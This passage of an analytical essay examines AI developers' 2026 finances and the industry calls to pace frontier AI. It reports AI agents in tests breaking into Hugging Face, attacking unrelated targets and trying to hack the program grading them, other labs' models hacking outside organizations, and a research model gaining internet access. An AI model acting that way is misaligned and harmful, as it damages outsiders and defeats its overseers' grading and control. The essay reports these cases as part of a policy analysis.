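| Operating costs, 2025 | $12.7 billion | $34.0 billion |
| Share of those costs covered by revenue | 36% | 38% |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, third quarter of 2026 | profit of about $2.5 billion | loss of $10.9 billion |

In 2025, customers paid for little more than a third of what either Anthropic or OpenAI spent. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue of $33.2 billion covered 96 percent of its $34.5 billion in operating costs. OpenAI's revenue covered only about 48 percent of its adjusted costs in the third quarter. Its adjusted losses for the second and third quarters totaled $21 billion, about as much as it lost in all of 2025.

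Anthropic counts everything that customers pay for its models through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. But Anthropic also records the partners' fees as a cost, so the counting method affects its revenue much more than its profit. Comparing the two companies' operating results is therefore more informative than comparing their sales.

Anthropic's "adjusted" results leave out some real costs, including pay in shares and matching its employees' charitable donations. With those included, it lost $567 million in the third quarter. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of that came from changes in the value of financing instruments, mainly loans that investors can swap for shares. These instruments became more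 valuable because Anthropic did. Accounting rules count that increase as a loss, so very little of the $104 billion was money spent on the race.

Investors have been willing to cover the actual losses. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion. OpenAI recently raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026). At OpenAI's current rate of loss, $11 billion would last about three months. But its backers had reason to expect large losses, because The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to lose $47 billion in 2028 and to break even only around 2030. A company whose investors have accepted such a plan is under less pressure to save money than one would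 expect from its losses.

Anthropic's largest costs are still ahead. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by early November the company had signed purchase and lease contracts worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About half of that is due by the end of 2030. About $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. The company has enough cash to survive a bad year, but it can't meet these obligations for long unless revenue keeps growing.

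### What the compute bill buys

Developers use compute for final training runs, which produce the models they release; for other research, such as small experiments, failed runs and tests of new methods; and for inference. A cap would directly restrict only the largest training runs, so how much a developer could save depends on how it divides its compute among these uses.

Anthropic's published total combines these uses. The company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025 and $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. According to CNN Chile, it manages its chips as a single pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive, so the split between uses can change quickly.

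Inference is the easiest part to estimate because its cost affects the profit on each sale. Late in 2025, Anthropic expected to keep 47 percent of that year's revenue after paying for servers, including those for non-paying users. The other 53 percent of its $4.6 billion in revenue is about $2.4 billion, or a third of the year's compute bill. That leaves roughly $4.9 billion for research and training. These estimates are rough because they use a forecast rather than final accounts.

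The division of compute spending in 2026 is less certain. Sacra calculates that Anthropic earned $1.72 in the third quarter for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure, down from $2.08 in the second quarter but up from about 63 cents in 2025. Inference has probably become a larger part of the bill, since revenue has grown so much faster than compute spending. If inference cost 30 to 50 percent of third-quarter revenue, it made up about half to 86 percent of that quarter's $9.9 billion compute bill, so research and training could account for between a seventh and a half.

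The cost of final training runs is the hardest to determine from outside, because it depends on which chips the developer used, for how long, and how many abandoned attempts are counted. If final runs took a fifth of the $4.9 billion that Anthropic may have spent on research and training in 2025, a cap that halved their cost would have saved about $0.5 billion, or 7 percent of the company's compute bill. If they took half, the same cap would have saved about $1.2 billion, or 17 percent. Both fractions are assumptions, but they show that a strict limit on final runs could leave most of a developer's spending untouched.

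OpenAI paid close to half of its $34 billion in 2025 costs to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, but that total alone does not show how much went to training either.

### Companies that pay from other income

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta are profitable, but they are now spending more than they take in. The usual measure of this is free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure.

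| | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure planned for 2026 | $220 billion | about $200 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Latest free cash flow | −$42.4 billion (12 months) | −$9.1 billion (quarter) | −$2.1 billion (quarter) |
| Earlier free cash flow | +$14.8 billion (previous 12 months) | −$5.9 billion (previous quarter) | +$0.8 billion (previous quarter) |

Amazon spent $128 billion on capital projects in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Amazon's 2026 plan includes robots and satellites as well as data centers. Meta plans to spend almost twice as much as it did in 2025. Microsoft expected to spend about $170 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Microsoft also receives money from the race, since OpenAI pays it for computing and Anthropic has promised to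 spend at least $44.9 billion with it.

Alphabet can afford to slow down whenever it likes. In the third quarter, its operations generated $42.3 billion in cash, and its cloud revenue doubled from a year earlier to $30.7 billion. Free cash flow was negative because the company spent $51.4 billion on capital projects, up from $24 billion a year earlier. To help pay for this, it raised $84.8 billion in June by selling shares, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). It also sold $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Alphabet expects to spend $300 billion in 2027.

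A large part of Amazon's and Alphabet's spending goes to data centers that they rent to customers, rather than to competing for the best model. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported that sales at its cloud unit, Amazon Web Services, rose 39 percent from a year earlier to $46 billion. The unit earned $17.8 billion of the company's $28.1 billion operating profit. A limit on training might slow this business, but Amazon could still sell computing for inference.

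Meta is under more strain because it earns most of its money from advertising and has no comparable cloud business. Its quarterly free cash flow was $10.6 billion a year earlier. It had $83.7 billion of long-term debt at the end of June (Meta (2026)), and in October it was seeking to raise as much as $95 billion. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026) cites a filing in which Meta said it might need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. Some of Meta's trouble is unrelated to AI, since a $10 billion legal settlement over teenagers' safety accounted for much of the fall in its third-quarter profit.

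Investors have reacted inconsistently to AI spending. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent after its October results, a loss of more than $500 billion in market value, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026). But its search growth had also slowed, from 17 percent to 12 percent, so the cash figures may not have been the main cause. Meta's shares rose more than 5 percent on the evening it reported negative free cash flow, because its revenue had beaten expectations. Investors seem to object to the spending mainly when they doubt it will be profitable.

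### Chip suppliers and lenders

Chip suppliers have the opposite interest from developers that hope a cap on training compute will save them money. Anthropic uses chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so Google and Amazon both supply it and compete with it. A cap might protect Google's models from competition with Anthropic's but also reduce Anthropic's orders for Google's chips.

Some of the money invested in Anthropic goes back to its investors as payment for computing. Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic, and Amazon about $18 billion. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, whether or not it uses the capacity. Adding the investments to Anthropic's spending would therefore count some of the money twice.

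Suppliers can also lose money if a customer cuts back. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes deals in which a company created for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which makes chips, guarantees much of the debt. One deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another of $63 billion on the day Anthropic filed its prospectus. If Anthropic stopped renting, Broadcom could lose future sales and have to repay lenders, so it has a stronger reason to resist a slowdown than the German shipyards that needed battleship orders in 1913.

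These deals are much larger than Anthropic's debt. It had borrowed only $6.2 billion directly, all from Amazon, but by the end of June it had signed leases worth $321 billion that had not yet begun, up from about $50 billion in December. A long lease with no right to cancel is much like a loan, since the company must make the payments even if its revenue is lower than expected.

The chips also lose value quickly. A buyer pays for chips upfront but spreads the cost in its accounts over the years it expects to use them. Chips bought for $100 billion cost $20 billion a year if they last five years, but about $33 billion a year if better chips make them uncompetitive after three. In January, Meta (2026) forecast total expenses of $162–169 billion for the year and expected infrastructure costs, including the declining value of its equipment, to cause most of the increase from 2025.

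Short-lived equipment strengthens the cost argument for limits because a developer that wants to stay in the race has to buy new chips every few years. This replacement cycle also gives rivals regular chances to punish a breach. However, a developer that accepted a cap tomorrow would not save much right away, because its long contracts would still oblige it to pay most of what it had promised.

### Why cheaper results have not lowered total spending

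The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a customer satisfied with last year's results could buy them for about 8 percent of last year's price. The estimate covers the cost of getting an answer of a certain quality, not the cost of training the newest model.

Developers have not been able to keep the saving, because their rivals' costs fall too. In the contest between two equal firms for a prize of 100, each spends 25. Suppose that a dollar now buys each of them 13 times as much capability. The first firm's share of the prize becomes

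13x/(13x + 13y) = x/(x + y),

which is the same as before. Each firm therefore still spends 25, and both have much better models. A firm that kept the saving would fall behind the one that did not.

Lower prices also attract more use. Amazon's Bedrock service sells access to many developers' models. In the year to the third quarter, the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) it processed grew nearly 17-fold, and spending on it by Fortune 500 companies grew nearly sevenfold. If both figures described the same customers, the average price of a token would have fallen by about 59 percent. They cover different groups, so the calculation is rough, but it suggests that use has grown much faster than prices have fallen.

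Anthropic's results follow the same pattern. Its spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter was nearly five times as high as a year earlier, while its revenue was about twelve times as high. This revenue growth is the strongest evidence against treating all of the spending as a burden. A company that spends more on compute because customer demand is growing has no obvious reason to ask for a limit on it.

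But competition passes much of the saving on to customers. OpenAI's revenue grew almost 50 percent in the third quarter, partly because of aggressive price cuts. Discounts and lower prices on new models cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). When models as good as last year's become cheap, a developer has to train a better one to charge a high price.

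### Is the industry building too much?

The argument for building more computing capacity is that shortages have been more common than excess. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says customers are taking new computing almost as fast as the company installs it. Late in 2025 Anthropic expected revenue of $15.2 billion for all of 2026, but it earned more than twice that in nine months, so an outsider would have been wrong to call its growth plans reckless a year ago.

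Still, a developer must order computing years before it knows what customers will want. On a podcast early in 2026, Dario Amodei gave the example of a company that plans for revenue to grow tenfold but sees only fivefold growth. "If I'm just off by a year in that rate of growth," he said, the company goes bankrupt. At Anthropic's third-quarter ratio of $1.72 in revenue per dollar of compute, halving the revenue would leave 86 cents to pay for each dollar of compute, before any salaries.

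Each developer can be right to take this risk while the industry loses money. Suppose a developer can order one more dollar of computing for next year. The order brings in $1.72 if the demand appears and nothing if it doesn't, and the developer pays for it either way. Ignoring other costs, the order is worthwhile if the chance of demand is above 58 percent.

Suppose that customers who can't get enough computing from one developer move to a rival and stay there, and that keeping them is worth another 50 cents. Success then brings in $2.22, so the developer should buy if the chance of demand is above 45 percent. But those 50 cents only move from one company to another, so for the industry as a whole the purchase is worthwhile only above 58 percent. If the chance is 50 percent, every developer has good reason to order the computing, even though together they can expect to lose money.

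The 50-cent figure is invented, and nobody knows how likely demand is. Critics of the spending need to show that companies are building in this middle range, but strong sales so far suggest that they often have not been. Luke Lango, an independent analyst, said that Alphabet's problem in October was paying for its data centers, not a lack of customers.

Even when every data center is full, developers may also waste money if several of them each spend billions on research to produce models of similar quality. A mutual limit could save some of this money without turning any customers away. The cost argument for a limit is therefore stronger for research and training than for the larger sums that companies spend to serve users. However, outsiders know least about research and training costs.

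### What happens to a developer that holds back

AI developers that reserve too little compute in advance can end up paying more for it. In its third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion, about half of its compute bill, on capacity under short-term contracts that cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Demand had grown much faster than the company expected, so it probably had to pay extra for computing it had not ordered in time. In response, it has signed more long-term contracts.

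A developer can lose just as much money by falling behind in quality. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent in the third quarter, while OpenAI's rose from 18 percent to almost 50 percent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes this partly to disappointing Anthropic models and a strong new one from OpenAI, though he also mentions claims that people use AI less in summer. If he is right about the models, customers switch quickly enough that a developer would take a serious risk by cutting research when its rivals did not. Each developer's spending would then help it take customers from the others, as the cost argument requires, but cheating on an agreement would also be more rewarding.

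Meta has found savings elsewhere. It cut about 8,000 jobs in May 2026 and has said it will move money from its virtual reality business to AI. A company that can still pay for AI by cutting other departments or selling new shares doesn't yet need an agreement with its rivals to spend less.

According to Reuters, Amodei called for a slower release of new capabilities because of concerns about keeping AI systems under control. Developers have not publicly given expense as the reason for their proposals to slow down. As thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company refuses to slow down alone because it wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry. He also finds that Anthropic's central business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their more capable successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A developer with that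 plan would probably cut almost anything else before cutting research compute.

The developers may care more about cost than they admit. OpenAI, which is losing almost $11 billion a quarter, would have the most to gain from a cheaper race. But a company that proposed a joint limit to save money would face antitrust risk and might alarm the investors who fund its losses.

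## The 2026 calls by AI companies to slow down

In 2026, several companies funding the AI race called for it to slow down. In January, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believed that nobody could slow AI development. In September he urged the whole industry to do so, and on November 30 he announced that Anthropic would delay the start of training for its latest model by at least six weeks. By then, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had said they agreed with him. If the expense of the race gives developers a reason to accept mutual limits, it should have influenced what they asked for and what they were willing to give up.

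### Asking for a brake

In January, Dario Amodei's view was that AI was a risk to humanity's existence, but that if democracies slowed down, autocracies would carry on without them, according to Puel's (2026) summary in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*. By June, he wanted governments to be able to intervene. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for binding tests of new models and for the power to block dangerous releases, though he worried that politics was too slow for the task.

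In the same month, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let developers pause together. In a June blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI agreed that no single company should decide how fast AI develops and said that democratic governments should. Neither company was proposing to slow down yet.

On July 28 employees of the leading developers published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Amodei also signed, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Anthropic吁AI公司放缓开发 OpenAI与马斯克赞同*. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. They wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary, according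 to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

The petition's signatories wanted to slow down because of the danger of automated research, but they acknowledged that competition made it impractical for any company to do so alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that his company had helped shape the petition's language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

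### OpenAI's pauses

The petition came a week after OpenAI disclosed that, during a test, its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Anthropic, Meta and Google later reported that their models had also hacked outside organizations during testing, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

OpenAI soon slowed down briefly on its own, which the signatories had said no company could afford to do. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described that pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). On September 28 it halted the rollout of a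 new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns.

The pauses probably saved OpenAI very little money, since a company with a long-term computing contract has to pay whether or not it uses the chips. They also don't seem to have driven away many customers, as OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50 percent in the quarter when both pauses began. Any loss would appear later, if new models arrived late, but the delay was short. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

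OpenAI's written policy is more cautious about acting alone. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which sets out how it handles severe risks, the company reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The clause could slightly deter rivals from releasing such a system, because OpenAI would be a tougher competitor with looser safeguards. It could also let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else.

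### Amodei's essay of September 12

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than the petition and called on developers to slow the improvement of their models now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to its task, sacrificed some of its members for the group and tried to hack the program grading it. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

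He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behavior from the weaker models of the time. He argued that with current models, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives an outside team access like an employee's, so that the team can check its training and safety practices and report incidents.
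- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators and offered them desks, entry badges and company laptops, according to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*. Amodei wanted a law to make other companies do the same. Because laws take time, he also urged developers to start setting standards together voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

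Amodei described four levels of global agreement, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to Aditya Sinha's opinion column *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express. The level just below a full pause is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei modeled on the SALT missile talks. Sinha objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody outside a data center can tell whether the AI inside is training its successor or answering users' questions. Amodei called an agreement on a global pause unlikely, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

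Amodei came closest to the cost argument when he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The two firms that both cap their spending reasoned the same way, but they wanted to save money, while Amodei wanted more time for research.

Amodei put verification first and left punishment vague, which also makes more sense if developers are afraid than if they want to save money. A cap meant to save money depends on punishing firms that break it, while firms that fear a shared disaster, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, mainly need to see that the others have stopped. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf says he thinks the vagueness about punishment is a serious mistake. He points out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cited as a precedent, are effective because the government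 can impose severe penalties.

### Rivals agree and governments refuse

Altman endorsed the essay on the day it appeared and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote that Amodei was right and reshared his own 2023 warning (Financial Express, *‘We must slow the pace’*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

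Sinha remarks that endorsements which name no rate of progress require no sacrifice. That is a little unfair to Altman, who had agreed to let outsiders watch his company's work. The remark applies better to Musk, who soon qualified his endorsement. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Financially, this would be the worst kind of slowdown for a developer, which would pay for the training and give up the sales.

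President Donald Trump rejected the plan within three days. He called fear of AI a "hoax", said that whoever wins AI wins, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Industry leaders have probably never done that, but American cigarette makers offered in 1969 to give up broadcast advertising, and many businesses have asked for rules they expected to hurt competitors more than themselves. Amodei's plan would not stop Anthropic from selling the models it already has.

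Chinese state media were just as hostile. Alberto quotes the Global Times, which described the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The charge had some basis, since Amodei wrote in the essay that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible, and he backed tighter controls on chip exports to China. In a separate paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Germany turned down a comparable offer in 1912, when Churchill proposed a naval holiday that would have preserved Britain's lead.

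Amodei feared that China would break an agreement. He wrote that if the United States severely restricted its own AI and China secretly did not, China could gain geopolitical dominance. A permanent lead of this kind would make later punishment useless, so he had reason to want a large margin before trusting a treaty.

China's leaders may not see enough danger to want an agreement. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that Chinese companies have less computing power and expect runaway self-improvement to be a long way off. They are trying to move faster to catch up. Officials worry more about deepfakes, political dissent and harm to children, although they have begun to take AI cyberattacks seriously.

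Sinha's column describes a model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a two-player race that depends heavily on the players' beliefs about catastrophe. If both players would prefer to pause, the only obstacle may be each one's fear that the other will cheat. But if the player who is behind thinks a catastrophe would do it little harm, it speeds up as soon as the leader pauses. In the model, cutting that player's supply of chips does not solve this problem, but a greater fear of catastrophe does. Sinha therefore faults Amodei for devoting three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing information with China about incidents.

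In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, law professor Peter Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to throttle Chinese AI development unless China agrees to a mutual deal. Japan accepted second place in 1922, but it expected to fall further behind without a treaty. According to Chan, Chinese developers expect to narrow the gap.

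Despite their first reactions, the United States and China took small steps that month. They set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and on September 29 the White House issued its Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for controls and audits. According to Amodei, the accord also recommends measures similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry. It sets no limit on training compute, and Trump did not agree to slow the race.

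### Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) still described a pause in AI development as "infeasible and undesirable". He also announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its latest model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is dissatisfied with its progress on safety. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no specific incident had caused the decision and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

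Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the next one. Amodei asked for a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

He called the six-week delay substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is almost half of Anthropic's lead over a rival three months behind, and between about an eighth and a quarter of its lead over a Chinese developer 6 to 12 months behind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay now would hold back about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

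The delay is unlikely to save Anthropic much money. Its purchase and lease commitments for the year after September average about $8 billion every six weeks, and it must pay them on schedule. It can assign the chips to other research or to customers during the delay, and it has not said it will leave them idle.

The delay costs Anthropic money by postponing sales. At its third-quarter rate, the company earns about $7.8 billion in six weeks. If the new model would have raised revenue by a fifth, releasing it six weeks late would cost roughly $1.6 billion. The one-fifth is an assumption, and the company could lose more if customers moved to a rival and stayed.

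Amodei's announcement is also in some tension with the prospectus Anthropic had filed five weeks earlier. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company would slow down only if the whole industry did, but it has now accepted a small slowdown alone and left the larger one to be required by law.

### The share price on November 30

Anthropic had listed its shares on November 19, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering ever. On the day of Amodei's announcement, its shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45. When he first called for a slowdown in September, some online commentators expected it to hurt AI stocks, according to 龙's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*.

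The Associated Press report that gives the price does not explain why it rose. Investors may have wanted a slower race, either because they saw a sign that companies would eventually spend less or because they thought a careful Anthropic would face fewer lawsuits and accidents. They may also have been reacting to major results in cryptography that Anthropic published the same day. An internal model had found those results, so investors could have read them as evidence of how capable Anthropic's unreleased models were.

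The shares had also been trading for less than two weeks. An event study like those economists used for the cigarette advertising ban needs a longer record to establish how a share normally moves with the market. The rise therefore shows only that the day's good news outweighed any damage from the delay.

### What the companies gave up

| Date in 2026 | Who | Main reason given | What they gave up |
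|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic | Dangerous models | Nothing immediately |
| July 28 | 1,224 employees | Automated AI research | Nothing immediately |
| September 12 | Amodei | Faster AI progress and the Hugging Face attack | Some secrecy, to outside evaluators |
| September 12 | Altman | More capable models | Some secrecy, to outside evaluators |
| September | Musk | Long-standing fear of AI | Nothing |
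| September 20 | OpenAI | A research model's access to the internet | 11 days of training its top models |
| September 28 | OpenAI | Unauthorized behavior by GPT-6.1 Astra | An October release |
| November 30 | Anthropic | A higher standard of safety | At least six weeks before pretraining, and 14 days before new models assist research |

Everyone listed in the table gave danger as the reason to slow down, and nobody said that the race was too expensive. But antitrust risk gives companies a motive not to mention savings, so their actions are better evidence of their reasons than their statements are.

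Support for the campaign did not closely track financial strain, which suggests that saving money was not its main aim. Anthropic, which led the campaign, had just reported two profitable quarters before share-based pay and some other costs. Meta's free cash flow had turned negative, yet its chief executive helped to block a proposed self-regulatory body in August. OpenAI fits the cost argument better, because it was losing almost $11 billion a quarter and supported pacing early, but its two pauses followed safety problems rather than bad financial results.

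Developers asked for evaluators, safety tests and waiting periods, all of which would let them keep buying hardware. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing its listing and that xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, had raised $20 billion while their leaders were calling for restraint. If these companies had hoped for a cheaper race, one would also expect them to propose limits on spending, chips or compute, and they would hardly need so much new capital.

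Competition influenced the calls, mostly as a reason for delay. Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic in September, wrote that many safety researchers felt their companies were trapped, because less conscientious developers would replace them if they stopped, and they might help cause enormous harm if they continued. The cost argument starts from the same dilemma, but the loss Benton feared was not financial.

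### Would pacing protect the leaders?

Critics suspect another commercial motive. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Albergotti (2025) replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Anthropic's leaders were sincere and that the two sides honestly disagreed about the technology.

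Sincere people can still benefit from the rules they propose. Sinha cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. If developers needed a certificate to release models above some level of capability, the leaders could pay for it out of existing sales, but a newcomer would have to pay before it had any sales. Such a rule could keep the companies in the order they held when it took effect.

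The proposed self-regulator failed over this issue. By Sinha's account, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called Trump in August and told him the self-regulator would entrench the top three developers. They had interests of their own, since Meta and SpaceXAI trailed those three and Nvidia sells chips to all the competing developers. A few weeks later Musk, who owns SpaceXAI, endorsed Amodei's call for pacing, though he gave up nothing by doing so.

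Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not think the leading company should set the pace. Anthropic was about to go public and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf observes that Amodei's strong worries about AI were not enough to make him delay the listing.

Some replies to this criticism are weak. Sinha points out that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March and that companies rarely capture a regulator that is punishing them. But the Pentagon would not write the rules on training, and a company can be on bad terms with one part of a government while benefiting from another.

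Amodei's detailed proposals are better evidence against the charge. In his November essay, he opposed any broad federal law that would stop states from passing stricter rules. He also wanted AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with every regulation. A company that mainly wanted protection would have asked for the opposite on both points. This makes the simplest version of the capture theory less likely, but it doesn't settle the matter, because strict rules in fifty states could still burden a small rival more than Anthropic.

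Other critics see a cartel. Four subscribers sued the leading developers over the supposed agreement six days after the September essay. Sacks argued that two dominant companies need nobody's permission to slow down, and that the threat of lawsuits already gives them a reason to be careful. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay support his first point. Sinha agrees that liability is the right tool but notes that it works only after the harm is done. Nobody can insure against a global catastrophe, and the courts might not survive one. Sinha also rejects two chief executives' claim that customers abandon misaligned agents. The agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked outsiders, so OpenAI's customers had little reason to punish the company.

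The independence of the evaluators is also in doubt. Anthropic invites its evaluators in and keeps a narrow power to redact what they publish, whereas bank examiners are employed by the government. Sacks has noted that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed was alarming, but also very good publicity for a company that had just gone public or was about to.

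thezvi reports that the access has turned out to be less than employee-like, because the companies have trade secrets to protect even when they mean well. He also doubts that written risk assessments would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. Anthropic itself, he says, wrote one safety framework to satisfy California law and kept another for its real decisions.

### Alone, with rivals or by law

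Some of the steps a company takes alone may be good for business. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice and market pressure pushes others to copy it. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. On the day Anthropic committed to evaluators, Altman promised to admit them too, which is consistent with Amodei's account. thezvi objects that the strategy works well only if Anthropic stays near the front of AI development, which encourages its rivals to build more powerful models faster.

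A race to the top works best for measures that attract employees or customers without slowing a developer much, such as the use of evaluators. It works less well for long delays, and Anthropic has voluntarily accepted only a short one, of 14 days before a new model helps build the next. It wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long.

If a developer would otherwise produce a new generation of models every six months, and the wait simply added to this time, a 14-day wait would slow the developer by about 7 percent and a 60- to 90-day wait by 25 to 33 percent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model while they waited.

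The rival companies have no agreement with each other to slow down. In a CBS interview the day after his September essay, Amodei said that companies needed to agree on standards for safe releases, and perhaps on their pace, but that government had to be involved. Antitrust law is one reason there is no agreement. Another is that the companies have not settled what the terms would be, since Altman named no rate of progress and Musk did not expect research to slow at all.

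In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Under the pacing principle, the government would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. He wants government agencies, or outside bodies they license, to run mandatory tests. thezvi supports most of this but wants to know what would happen to a company that failed the tests.

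In the CBS interview, Amodei opposed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban artificial superintelligence and impose prison terms of up to 20 years. He argued that a complete ban would give up the medical benefits.

A legal wait could save developers some money as a side effect. If it cut the number of model generations each year by a quarter, and final training runs stayed the same size, the industry would spend a quarter less on those runs. But nothing in the five principles would prevent a developer from using the extra weeks to assemble more chips and train a larger model.

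## What a cap on training compute would cost each developer

Published proposals would cap training compute at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range. The lowest cap would have ruled out GPT-4, a model from 2023, while the highest would allow twice the compute of the largest training run whose size is publicly known. A developer's gain or loss would depend on the level of the cap and on what it could do with the chips it no longer needed for training.

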